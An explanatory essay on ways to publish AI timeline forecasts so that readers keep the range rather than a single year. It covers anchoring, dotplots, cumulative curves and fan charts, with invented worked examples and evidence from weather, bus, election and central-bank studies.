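# Ways of presenting AI forecasts so that they are not reduced to a single number

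## What is lost when a forecast becomes one number

An AI forecast is an estimate of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or of how likely some event is along the way. Ministers use such forecasts to set budgets, and executives use them to decide what to build. Forecasters usually consider a range of dates possible, some much more likely than others, and for advanced AI that range often spans decades. By the time a forecast reaches a minister, it has often been reduced to a single year.

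A forecast is reduced to one number when a reader, or someone retelling it, keeps one figure and drops its range, conditions or alternatives. Several formats are meant to prevent this. Central banks draw fan charts, in which the line of past data opens into shaded bands. Other forecasters publish the whole distribution, give probabilities that hold only if a named event occurs, or present several scenarios side by side. Some define words such as "likely", and some plot the answers of many forecasters as a histogram. Most of the controlled experiments on whether these formats work used temperatures, storms, prices or climate projections, so applying their results to AI forecasts is an inference.

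### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI milestone has not happened by 1 January 2027, and a forecaster describes the wait from that day with a probability distribution, which states how likely each possible outcome is. The distribution is lognormal, with a median of 5 years and a log standard deviation of 1. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so going one standard deviation above the median multiplies the wait by about 2.7, and going one below divides it by the same amount. There is roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 1.8 and 13.6 years. Because the wait cannot be shorter than zero but can be very long, the curve rises steeply, peaks early and trails off to the right.

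| Summary | Wait in years | Date | Chance that the milestone has come by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% point | 1.39 | May 2028 | 10% |
| Mode | 5/e = 1.84 | November 2028 | 16% |
| Median | 5 | 1 January 2032 | 50% |
| Mean | 5√e = 8.24 | March 2035 | 69% |
| 90% point | 18.0 | January 2045 | 90% |

The mode is the most likely value, where the curve peaks. The median has a 50% chance on either side of it. The mean is the average wait over many imagined repetitions, and a few waits of thirty or fifty years are enough to pull it well past the median. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, here about mid-2028 to the start of 2045, with a 10% chance of an earlier arrival and a 10% chance of a later one.

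Each of these summaries is the best single guess under some scoring rule. The mode is best if only a near-exact hit counts, the median if the penalty is the size of the miss, and the mean if the penalty is the square of the miss. But a newspaper could honestly report the same forecast as "most likely in 2028", "even odds by 2032" or "expected in 2035", and readers would think these came from three forecasters who disagreed. Choosing a better summary does not help much. The median is the usual recommendation, but the chance that the milestone arrives within a year of it, in 2031 or 2032, is only 16%.

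Real AI forecasts can be just as lopsided. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. As of March 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had its mode in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ordinary phrases don't make clear which of these figures a speaker means. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Kokotajlo's co-author Lifland said that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. The press confused the two in early 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts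 have changed since AI 2027* corrected the mistake.

Intervals can be tested by their coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, compared with the share promised. A single outcome is not enough for this test. If the milestone arrives in 2046, the forecaster may have been wrong, or this may be the one case in ten expected to fall above an 80% interval. Over a hundred such forecasts, about eighty outcomes should fall inside. People often make their intervals too narrow, so publishing a range does not guarantee that it is wide enough. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reviewed studies in which judges gave 98% intervals for many quantities. In most of the studies, about 30% of the true values fell outside the intervals, where 2% should have.

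### Four things that go by the name of anchoring

People who complain that readers "anchor on one figure" may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ. (Central bankers add a confusion of their own: in their papers, "anchored" expectations are ones that stay close to the official forecast, which is what the bank wants.)

In psychology, anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward a number they have already seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in groups that got 10 and 45% in groups that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

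Unlike the number on the wheel, a published year carries some information, so a reader who moves toward it is behaving partly sensibly. An experiment with AI forecasts would have to measure how much of the movement is excessive. Forecasters are also drawn toward single numbers, so a range can be influenced by one before any reader sees it. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the narrow intervals partly to people starting from their best estimate and adjusting too little. When they asked one group for values that the truth had only a 10% chance of lying beyond on one side, it lay beyond them 24% of the time. A second group, who were given the first group's typical values and asked to state the odds, erred in the other direction, giving an average chance of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

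Readers can also mistake an uncertainty range for a definite forecast. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, call this the deterministic construal error. They showed people a weather forecast in which a bracket around the predicted temperature marked the range with an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. Dashed lines, blurred ends and moving the key inside the picture did not help. When the researchers gave the same information in words alone, 94% identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

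Readers could misread an AI forecast in a similar way, though the weather studies did not test this. Someone who sees a bar from 2028 to 2045 could think that AI will start to arrive in 2028 and finish arriving in 2045. A milder mistake is to treat the ends of the bar as hard limits. *Uncertainty Visualization* (Padilla, Kay and Hullman, 2020) describes how people who see a contour line around a natural disaster on a map think of the area inside as dangerous and places just outside as safe. Readers who treated the invented forecast the same way would take mid-2028 as the earliest possible date and 2045 as the latest, and would ignore the fifth of the probability that lies outside that range.

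It is less clear how readers interpret a single figure. Ord thinks that almost everyone would understand "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", but he cites no experiment, and the evidence from weather forecasts points somewhat the other way. Joslyn and Savelli asked participants for the highest and lowest temperatures that would not surprise them, and people who had seen only a single figure named a wider range than people who had seen the 80% interval. They knew from experience that forecasts are sometimes wrong. Ord may well be right about AI, because nobody has as much experience comparing AI forecasts with outcomes as people have with daily weather forecasts. If he is, reducing a forecast to one number loses more in AI than in weather.

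People other than the forecaster, such as journalists and briefing writers, drop the range before readers see it. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, spoke about the next EU budget. When the current budget was negotiated, she said in the text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and now the expectation was "already next year". She was arguing that budgets must be flexible because nobody knows what is coming, but her example gave two dates without ranges.

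More than 70 scientists asked the European Commission President to withdraw the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter traced the claim to remarks by technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. The scientists objected to the claim's source, but its reduction to a single year is a separate problem. Ord quotes Amodei writing, three months before the speech, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by "2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". That is a bold forecast about something more specific than human-like reasoning, and it is not certain that the Commission drew on it. But it included a "possibly", a second year and an outer limit. The speech gave only one year, which could prove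 correct and still be a poor account of the range behind it.

Scholarly articles also leave out parts of a forecast when they cite it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at the 2023 round of a large survey of AI researchers, which had asked about full automation in two ways. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*. The definitions are so close that the answers should nearly agree. Of the first twenty citing articles he found, six gave only the task result, one gave both, and none gave only the occupation result. The sample is small, but it clearly favours the earlier date. Adamczewski concludes that withholding a headline result is largely futile, because one will spread anyway, and that the survey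 team should write it themselves, using two points on the distribution instead of the median year.

The last of the four is planning for only one case, which a person can do even while understanding the range perfectly. On Ord's reading, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for something with a 65% chance of not happening. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes a minister who hears that experts do not know and takes this as permission to assume any date in the credible range. He compares the minister to a town beside a volcano that may erupt within a year or in ten. The town needs an evacuation plan for the early case and earthworks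 for the late one.

The best date to be ready by depends on what being late or early would cost the reader, so no single published date suits everyone. Suppose that each year of being caught unprepared costs a ministry nine times as much as each year of being ready too soon. In the invented forecast, the date that minimizes its average cost is then the 10% point, in mid-2028. For a company that uses the same forecast but whose two costs are equal, that date is the median, 2032. A forecaster who gives them only one year makes this trade-off for them without knowing their costs.

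A format can therefore prevent one of these failures without preventing the others. Plain wording nearly eliminated the misreading of the temperature bracket, but a headline writer can still pick one year from a sentence that gives two. Leaving out the median removes one anchor, but readers may anchor on the early end of the range instead. A reader can also remember "2028 to 2045" correctly and still plan for 2045 because it is convenient.

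There is also a case for giving a single number. A commenter under Ord's essay told friends that it "could well be between 2030 and 2040" and found that most people thought this vague and unhelpful. He guessed that three numbers would confuse nine in ten of them. Ord said he did not yet know the best answer. If readers ignore a range, it is no better than a single year they remember, which is a reason to test formats on readers before relying on them.

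### What to ask of a format

Four questions separate a format that works from one that merely looks careful.

Some time after seeing the invented forecast, readers should still recall a range. If asked when the milestone will come, they should say something like "between 2028 and 2045", or at least give two dates. Answering only "2032" counts as a failure, even though 2032 is the correct median.

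A test can check whether readers judge the spread correctly, because questions about it have right answers. Under the invented forecast, the chance of arrival before 2030 is 30%, and the chance that the milestone has still not come by the start of 2040 is 17%. The wording of the test matters a good deal. Joslyn and Savelli point out that most studies tell participants in advance that a chart shows uncertainty, something a newspaper reader would have to notice unaided. They recommend starting with an open question about what the picture means, and showing different formats to different people.

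One test of a forecast range is whether it changes what readers decide. A range that changes no decision may still be honest, but it has not helped anyone prepare. Decisions should be measured separately from understanding, because the two do not always match. In the temperature studies, people given the 80% interval made better choices about when to issue a freeze warning, although earlier work had found that most participants could not accurately explain such an interval in their own words.

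Whether readers pass the range on shows in what they write or tell others, such as a line in a briefing, a headline or a citation. Adamczewski's count of citing articles is a small measurement of this kind. It can show which figure was repeated, but not whether the people who repeated it had understood the rest of the forecast.

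## Publishing the whole distribution

Publishing the whole distribution lets readers look up the part their decision depends on. In the invented example, the ministry can find the 10% point and the company can find the median, so the forecaster does not have to guess which of them is reading. The forecaster still has to define exactly what event the distribution is about and choose how to show it.

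### Defining the milestone

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for two milestones. An "Automated Coder" has arrived once a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both are much more clearly defined than "human-level AI", but people could still argue about when either has arrived, because no company is likely to face the choice in the first definition and "virtually all" can be read more or less strictly. Such wording matters a great deal, as the gap between the task and occupation results in the survey of AI researchers showed.

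A definition should also specify whether a system counts while it is still inside a laboratory, and whether the forecast allows for governments slowing the work down. The AI Futures forecasters left the slowdown question unclear until later in 2026, when they noticed that some of them had been assuming no slowdown while their documentation implied the opposite. They decided that all their dates would assume work proceeds as fast as technically feasible.

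The definition should also include the date of issue, because a distribution changes as time passes, even if nothing happens. Suppose that, in the invented forecast, 2029 begins with the milestone not yet reached and no other news. The 18% of the probability assigned to earlier dates is eliminated, and the median moves from January 2032 to April 2033. A reader who has seen only the two medians will think the forecaster changed their mind.

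Some forecasters also think the milestone may never come. They should print the probability of this beside the chart, since a curve drawn to reach 100% cannot show it.

### Curves and tables

A density curve shows how concentrated the probability is around each date, so a reader can easily see that the invented forecast is lopsided. It is harder to read a probability from the curve, because its height (about 13% *per year* at the November 2028 peak) is not itself a probability. To find the chance of arrival before 2030, the reader has to estimate what share of the area under the curve lies to the left of that date.

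The peak also depends on how the forecaster draws the axis. On a logarithmic axis, where equal steps multiply the wait instead of adding to it, the same distribution is a symmetrical bell that peaks at five years, in 2032. Both charts are correct, but a reader who takes the highest point as "the forecast" will get 2028 from one and 2032 from the other.

A cumulative curve shows the chance that the milestone has come by each date. If the curve is at 30% at the start of 2030 and 68% at the start of 2035, the chance of arrival between those dates is 38%. The curve has no peak to mistake for a prediction, although readers can still look for the point where it crosses 50%. The most likely dates are harder to see, because they are where the curve is steepest and few people look for steepness. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1987 experiment by Ibrekk and Morgan in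 which people found cumulative curves unfamiliar, needed training to use them and had particular trouble finding the mean. Forecasters can also turn the curve upside down to show the chance that the milestone has *not* yet come, which suits readers who want to know how likely it is that there is still time.

Percentile tables are exact and can be pasted into an email intact. Most forecasters fix the probabilities and list the date for each, as in the table of summaries for the invented forecast. Fixing the dates and listing the probabilities is often more useful, because budgets and terms of office are tied to dates. With either table, anyone can still quote one row and omit the rest. 50+1, an American election forecaster, puts tables low on its 2026 forecast page to hold everything that its maps and headline figures leave out. That is sensible for readers who scroll down, but others will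 miss the tables.

### Twenty dots

Kay and colleagues devised the quantile dotplot, which keeps the shape of a density curve but lets the reader count dots. To make one with 20 dots, the forecaster cuts the distribution into 20 slices of 5% probability each and puts a dot at the middle of each slice, which means at the 2.5% point, the 7.5% point and so on up to 97.5%. The forecaster then stacks dots that fall close together. Plotting 20 random draws would be simpler, but the picture would be different each time.

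In the invented forecast, each dot sits 5 × *e*^z years after 1 January 2027, where z is the matching point on a standard bell curve. The first dot marks the 2.5% point, where z is −1.96, which puts it at 0.70 years, in September 2027. The next three fall in March 2028, around the start of August 2028 and in mid-December 2028. Four of the 20 dots fall before the end of 2028, so a reader who counts them gets a 20% chance, while the exact figure is 18%.

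| Milestone has come by the start of | Exact chance | Dots to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 18% | 4 of 20 |
| 2030 | 30% | 6 of 20 |
| 2032 | 50% | 10 of 20 |
| 2035 | 68% | 14 of 20 |
| 2040 | 83% | 17 of 20 |
| 2050 | 94% | 19 of 20 |

Counting dots up to a date gives a probability that is off by at most 2.5 percentage points, far less than anyone's real uncertainty about AI. Readers can also start with the risk they will accept and find the matching date. The charting tool Vega has a template, *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, in which someone willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 counts two dots from the left to find out when to be at the stop. A ministry willing to be caught unprepared one time in ten would also count two dots, which gives March 2028, close to the exact 10% point in May.

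The forecaster still has to choose how far the axis runs and how wide the columns are. The last dot falls in mid-2062, so either the axis runs that far or the dot goes into a box marked "after 2050". With one-year columns, the tallest stack is 2028, with three dots, and it looks like a prediction. With two-year columns, 2027–28 and 2029–30 tie for tallest at four dots each, so neither stands out.

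Animated draws show one possible outcome at a time, replacing it every fraction of a second. They are particularly good at showing how two quantities move together, as the blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* points out. Each frame could give a date for the Automated Coder and a date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in the same imagined future, so a viewer would see how long the gap between them tends to be, which two separate curves cannot show. However, a viewer who wants a precise answer has to spend time watching more frames, and a screenshot of one frame shows only one possible outcome.

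### Catching a bus

Bus passengers face a smaller version of the ministry's problem. Kay and colleagues showed arrival predictions to 541 people, nine in ten of whom used a bus-arrival app. The predictions came in four formats: a density curve, 20 dots, 100 dots and 50 thin stripes. After a short tutorial, everyone used each format once. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to answer questions such as how likely the bus was to come within ten minutes.

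People's estimates were slightly too high on average with every format, so the researchers focused on how much the estimates varied. When the true chance was 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the density curve, 13 with 100 dots and 16 with the stripes. People can tell how many dots are in a group of up to about four without counting, and the stacks in the 20-dot version were rarely taller than that. With 100 dots, they apparently gave up counting and judged the area, as they would with a curve. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and it was the only format in which higher confidence went with smaller errors. But they preferred the look of the density curve, rating it 66 out of 100, against 43 for the 20 dots.

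*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) examined the decisions people made using a display, whereas the previous experiment measured how accurately they read one. In the 2018 study, 408 online workers each made 40 decisions about when to leave for a bus. They earned coins for time spent on something enjoyable and for arriving early, lost coins for waiting at the stop, and received real money in proportion to their total. Each person used the same display for all 40 decisions, out of ten being tested. One showed only a predicted arrival time. The others were dotplots with 20 or 50 dots, an upside-down cumulative curve, a density curve with and without a marked interval, an interval alone, and three versions of a sentence giving the chance that the bus would come at a certain time or later.

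By the last decision, people with 50 dots were earning 97% of what a perfect decision-maker would expect to earn, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the predicted time. The cumulative curve did nearly as well, while the density curve and the interval did worse. Sentences quoting a 60% or a 99% chance worked almost as well as 20 dots, but the sentence quoting 85% was hardly better than showing no uncertainty. The researchers suspect that a single probability helps only when it suits the decision.

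Five points is a modest gain, since people with a single figure were already doing fairly well. The larger benefit was fewer bad decisions. The researchers' model predicts that more than 95% of final decisions made with 50 dots would earn at least 80% of the best possible payoff, while many made with only a predicted time would still earn less than 70%.

This experiment comes closest of those here to measuring reliance on a single figure, because its comparison group had only one figure to rely on. It does not show whether people who had the dots would have ignored them in favour of a marked best estimate. Half the displays included such a mark, but the researchers pooled the two versions after pilot tests found little difference between them. Participants also improved with practice, because they saw after each choice when the bus had come. Readers of an AI forecast don't get forty rounds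 of practice on the same milestone, so they are more like these participants on their first decision than on their last. People using the dots or the cumulative curve did fairly well from the start, which is somewhat reassuring.

These results partly support a common objection to publishing distributions, that most readers cannot read a density curve. People in the first bus study read probabilities from one only a little less consistently than from 20 dots, but they were mostly regular users of the app and had just had a tutorial. In the second study, the density curve was one of the less helpful displays for making decisions. A forecaster writing for general readers should therefore lead with about 20 dots and put a table of dates and probabilities underneath. The density curve can go in an appendix for readers who prefer it.

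A few readers do not want to see uncertainty in any form. Five participants in the study by Kay and colleagues feared that if the app showed them the uncertainty, missing a bus would become their own fault. Ministers have more reason than bus passengers to want someone else to blame, and changing the chart will not change that.

### Intervals around an average

A forecaster who shows uncertainty honestly can still mislead readers by showing it about the wrong thing. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder farthest wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of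 the time.

Some participants saw a 95% interval for the *average* slide, which was about a metre either way because the researchers had computed it from 1,000 slides. Others saw a 95% interval for a *single* slide, which for the standard boulder ran from about 70 to 130 metres. Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those shown the interval for the average estimated on average that the special boulder would win 86% of the time. Those shown the interval for single slides said 67%, which is still too high but much closer. They were also willing to pay less for the boulder, 50 Ice Dollars instead of 80, though a player maximising expected winnings would have paid 17.5. Explaining both intervals in the caption narrowed the difference to 54 against 72.

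The researchers ran a second experiment, with 1,830 people left after the same check, and added animated draws and a chart with a longer axis. Animated draws did about as well as the interval for single slides, and the longer axis helped only somewhat. This time participants also placed 100 balls in bins to show the distribution they had in mind. The true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. With the interval for the average, people's distributions had a standard deviation of about 11 metres, so they believed the slides were more predictable than they really were. With the interval for single slides or the animation, the standard deviation was about 17.5 metres.

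An AI forecaster could easily make the same mistake. Suppose someone runs the invented forecast as a computer simulation with 1,000 runs and reports the median with a 95% interval for that median. The interval is centred on the start of 2032 and is less than a year wide, but it measures only how precisely the runs estimate the median. The 95% interval for the date of the milestone runs from September 2027 to mid-2062. Surveys carry the same risk, because with enough respondents the average answer becomes very precise even if each respondent knows little. A published interval should be for the outcome and labelled as such.

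Hofman and colleagues measured how much spread people believed there was. They did not examine whether anyone had reduced the distribution to a single number, but their measure comes closer to that question than those used in most chart experiments.

### Dots in an election

The bus and boulder studies used invented stakes, and people may react differently to a forecast they care about. For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023) built a forecasting site for the 2022 US governor elections and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. After an initial survey, 1,020 of them looked at the forecast for their state before election day, and 884 came back afterwards to see it compared with the result. Each person saw one of four displays: a single dotplot with 100 dots, a pair of dotplots, a pair of shaded intervals, or an animation in which balls fell through a board of pegs and piled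 up into a dotplot.

The study measured emotions, trust and intention to vote, all on seven-point scales. It did not test whether people read the charts accurately or took away only the predicted winner. Seeing a forecast raised people's trust in its reliability by half a point or more on average, and the differences between displays were small. In Nevada, the one state where the favourite lost, trust was about 0.3 points lower than the researchers' model predicted for a correct forecast. The researchers found no sign that any of the four displays protected trust better than the others. If the year an AI forecaster called most likely passes without the predicted event, a good chart probably won't protect their reputation either.

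In the preliminary interviews, 12 of 13 people took a dot, or some other mark on the chart, for something real, such as a vote, a district or a poll, so the researchers printed beside the chart that one dot stood for one election outcome. In an AI forecast, the natural mistake would be to take each dot for an expert and read "four dots before the end of 2028" as "four experts out of twenty say 2028". The label should read something like "each dot is one of 20 equally likely dates". Some viewers also found the falling balls random or unscientific.

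Yang, Mortenson and colleagues (2024), in *In Dice We Trust*, followed up with three experiments on 498 people, who went through ten simulated presidential elections and could choose which forecasting site to consult. Eight of the ten forecasts were right, according to Northwestern University's *Building informative and trustworthy election forecasts* (2024). Over the ten rounds, participants kept much more trust in a plain text summary and a dotplot than in the intervals and the falling balls. This supports using text, which a forecaster can put in the first line of a briefing.

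Readers can trust a forecast without understanding it, and the same paper describes a misreading that none of these displays is sure to prevent. People may correctly report a 71% chance of winning, which one well-known forecast gave Hillary Clinton on the last day of the 2016 campaign, but privately treat it as a certainty. The researchers tried changing the displayed distributions to offset this habit, but the changes made little or no difference to trust on average.

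### The AI Futures Model

The most developed public display of full distributions in AI forecasting is the AI Futures Model, a website built around a simulation of AI progress. Its forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland, each enter their own values for the simulation's inputs and publish separate distributions under their own names. In the update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Averaging the new medians would have produced a date in 2029, which was neither forecaster's median. Both medians have since moved earlier.

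Keeping them apart also lets readers see what the forecasters changed. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time for AI systems' "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks the systems can complete. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the length of task he thought an Automated Coder must manage with 80% reliability, from three years to one. A reader who thinks one year is far too short can change it back to three on the site and see how the dates move.

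The forecasters then adjust the simulation's output by judgment and publish the result separately. In a later update, a third forecaster thought the simulation's estimate of about a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60% to allow for factors the simulation left out. This is good practice because a distribution taken directly from a model covers only the kinds of uncertainty its builders thought to include.

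Nobody seems to have tested what visitors learn from the site. Changing an assumption and watching the date move might teach them how much any single date depends on the assumptions, or they might keep adjusting until the site shows the year they already believed in. The display also can't do much for people who never visit the site. The group's written update for the first quarter gives its "bottom line" as a pair of shifts in the medians, and that is the part a hurried journalist is most likely to copy.

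## Drawing ranges and fan charts

A range is the shortest way to publish uncertainty, but it means little without a stated probability. Someone could honestly summarize the invented milestone forecast as "mid-2029 to late 2036", "mid-2028 to the start of 2045" or "the end of 2027 to late 2052", which are its 50%, 80% and 90% intervals. A reader who gets only the dates can't tell whether a range is narrow because the forecaster is confident or because the range covers a low probability.

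A fan chart shows the range at successive dates, and its bands usually widen because the distant future is harder to predict. Forecasters can draw one only for a quantity that has a value at every date, such as inflation or the length of task that an AI model can finish.

### Building the fan

In a second invented forecast, the best public model at the start of 2027 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. The forecaster is unsure how fast this length will grow, and describes the number of doublings per year with a bell curve that has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After *t* years at *g* doublings a year, the length is 10 × 2^(*gt*) hours. A pace of 1.36 doublings a year gives the 10% point at each date, and a pace of 2.64 gives the 90% point.

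| End of | 10% point | 25% point | Median | 75% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26 hours | 32 | 40 | 51 | 62 |
| 2028 | 66 hours | 100 | 160 | 255 | 389 |
| 2029 | 169 hours | 317 | 640 | 1,290 | 2,426 |

The forecaster draws one line through the 25% points and another through the 75% points, then shades the area between them in a dark colour. This is the 50% band. Drawing lines through the 10% and 90% points and shading out to them in a lighter colour gives the 80% band, which includes the dark one. A legend that puts "80%" beside a patch of the light colour is misleading, because the two light strips hold only 15% of the probability each. The legend should also mention that the remaining 20% lies in the white space above and below the fan.

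A linear axis that reaches the top edge, at 2,426 hours, compresses everything before 2028 into a thin strip. A logarithmic axis fixes this and makes the fan open evenly around the median, but readers may not notice that the top edge is nearly four times the median and the bottom edge about a quarter of it. Labels such as "a working week" (40 hours) and "a working year" (about 2,000 hours) help by showing that the 80% interval for the end of 2029 runs from about a month's work to more than a year's.

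The probabilities apply to each date separately. In this example, each imagined future has a steady pace, so a future outside the band at the end of 2027 stays outside. Real measurements fluctuate more. If misses at the three dates were independent, only 51% of futures would stay inside the 80% band at all three. The caption should therefore specify 80% "at each date".

Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998) explain in *The Inflation Report projections* how the Bank of England made its fan charts, the first of which it published in February 1996. The Bank began with the single most likely path for inflation rather than a list of percentiles. It set the width of the fan from its own forecast errors over the previous ten years, adjusted by judgment, and then decided how far the fan should lean to one side. In 1997, for example, many British households received windfalls when their building societies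 became banks. The Bank thought they would probably spend little of the money in the first year, but that spending was much more likely to exceed its central estimate than to fall below it. It simulated such alternatives, weighted each by its probability and used the total as the gap between the mean and the mode. A forecaster of task length could do the same. A 20% chance of a breakthrough that adds two doublings by the end of 2028 would put the mean 0.4 doublings above the mode.

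The Bank also drew its bands differently. It began at the mode and moved outward on both sides, keeping the two edges equally likely, until the band held 10% of the probability. It coloured this band the deepest red, then added paler pairs of bands until they covered 90%. For inflation, where the fan leaned only a little, the result was close to a fan drawn from percentiles, but for a lopsided AI forecast the two can be very different. In the invented forecast, the most likely task length at the end of 2029, measured in hours, is 217. The Bank's rule would put the darkest colour there, although there is an 85% chance that the true length will be greater.

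Past forecast errors are a good starting point for the width of a fan because they include mistakes that the forecaster's model leaves out. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) describes the Federal Reserve's plan to base its fans on the square root of the average squared error. AI forecasters seldom have such a record. Someone who began publishing forecasts of task length in 2025 has at most a couple of one-year errors and no three-year errors. In that case, the forecaster should note in the caption that the wide end of the fan is based on judgment.

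### Quantities and single events

A fan chart suits AI forecasts of things that people measure repeatedly, such as task length, computing power or the score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models). Benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so the fan narrows to almost nothing as models approach that ceiling. The narrowing looks like growing certainty, but it only means that few questions on the test are still hard for the models.

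A fan chart doesn't suit a forecast of when a single event will happen. An AI milestone has either happened by the end of 2029 or it hasn't, so there is no middle value to draw bands around. A cumulative curve, a plot of 20 dots or a horizontal bar with a stated probability works better.

A forecaster can, however, read a fan sideways to get a date. If the invented fan continues into 2031, a horizontal line at 640 hours, or about four months' work, meets the upper edge of the 80% band in April 2029, the median at the end of 2029 and the lower edge around the start of June 2031. The two outer dates form an 80% interval for when models will reach that task length, provided that the length they can manage never falls. To get an interval for a milestone, someone must also decide what task length the milestone requires. When Kokotajlo cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder must manage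 from three years to one, he in effect lowered the horizontal line, which makes every date read from the fan earlier.

### Checking coverage

Anyone can later check a fan chart against what happened. For example, if an AI forecaster published one-year-ahead fan charts for 20 benchmarks, readers could compare them with the results a year later.

| Where the result fell | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|
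| Inside the 50% band | 10 | 6 |
| Inside the 80% band | 16 | 12 |
| Below the 80% band | 2 | 1 |
| Above the 80% band | 2 | 7 |

The 80% band contained 12 of the 20 results, or 60%. Some shortfall is normal with so few results. A well-calibrated forecaster would get 14 or fewer inside the band about one time in five, but 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so this forecaster's bands are probably miscalibrated. The last two rows show that seven of the eight misses were above the band, so the forecaster mostly underestimated progress. Widening the bands would improve coverage, but moving them up would help more.

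That 3% is right only if the 20 results are independent, which they probably aren't. One unexpectedly strong model can score higher than forecast on all 20 benchmarks, so a single forecasting mistake can look like many.

The Bank had the same difficulty with its own record. *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2005) compared the fans with what later happened. (The MPC, or Monetary Policy Committee, sets British interest rates.) One year ahead, 15 of 24 inflation figures, or 63%, fell inside the 50% band. Two years ahead, 18 of 22 did, or 82%. The Bank published a new fan every quarter, so neighbouring forecasts covered mostly the same months. The 22 forecasts spanned a little over five years, which leaves room for only two or three that do not overlap. If all 22 had been independent, a result as lopsided as 18 would come up about once in 500 tries with bands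 of the right width, which would suggest that the fans were too wide. Because the forecasts overlapped so much, the evidence is weaker than that. The paper draws no strong conclusion, which seems right.

They found a clearer fault in the Bank's forecasts of economic growth. One quarter ahead, 12 results were above the 98% point, where only about one in fifty should fall if the fan is accurate. This happened mainly because statisticians kept revising the published growth figures, so the Bank was wrong about current growth as well as future growth. The Bank responded by widening the early part of the fan. AI measurements can also change after they are published, when testers correct faulty questions or run a model again with better tools. A fan that starts from a single point leaves out this uncertainty.

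A fan based on past errors can also be too narrow if the past was unusually calm. The width of the Bank's inflation fan almost halved between 1998 and 2005 as turbulent years dropped out of its ten-year window. Elder and colleagues could not fully explain the calm and warned that it might not last. An AI forecaster who sets a fan's width from three years of steady doubling also risks making it too narrow.

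Reviewers judge a fan by how narrow its bands are as well as by its coverage, because good coverage alone doesn't make a fan useful. A forecaster could get exactly 80% coverage by publishing "between 0% and 100%" for eight of ten benchmarks and an impossible score for the other two. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) judged the Bank's fans on both coverage and narrowness, and found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the growth fans less so.

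### Bernanke's advice to abolish them

In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop fan charts. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and received "little attention from the public" (Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses by economists). In its response, the Bank accepted that fan charts had not proved an effective way of telling people about economic risks (Bank of England, 2024).

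The complaint about foundations is partly justified. The width of a Bank of England fan chart reflected both past errors and the committee's judgment, so outsiders could not tell how much came from each. An AI forecaster who combines a simulation with personal judgment will face the same complaint, and can answer it by publishing the range with and without that judgment.

The lack of public attention is weaker evidence against fan charts than it looks. Sushil Wadhwani, a contributor to the collection, pointed out that only a tiny fraction of the British population reads the Bank's publications. People who never open a report won't see even a good chart, and replacing the chart won't reach them either. AI forecasters therefore have a reason to put the range in the sentence that journalists will copy, whatever chart accompanies it.

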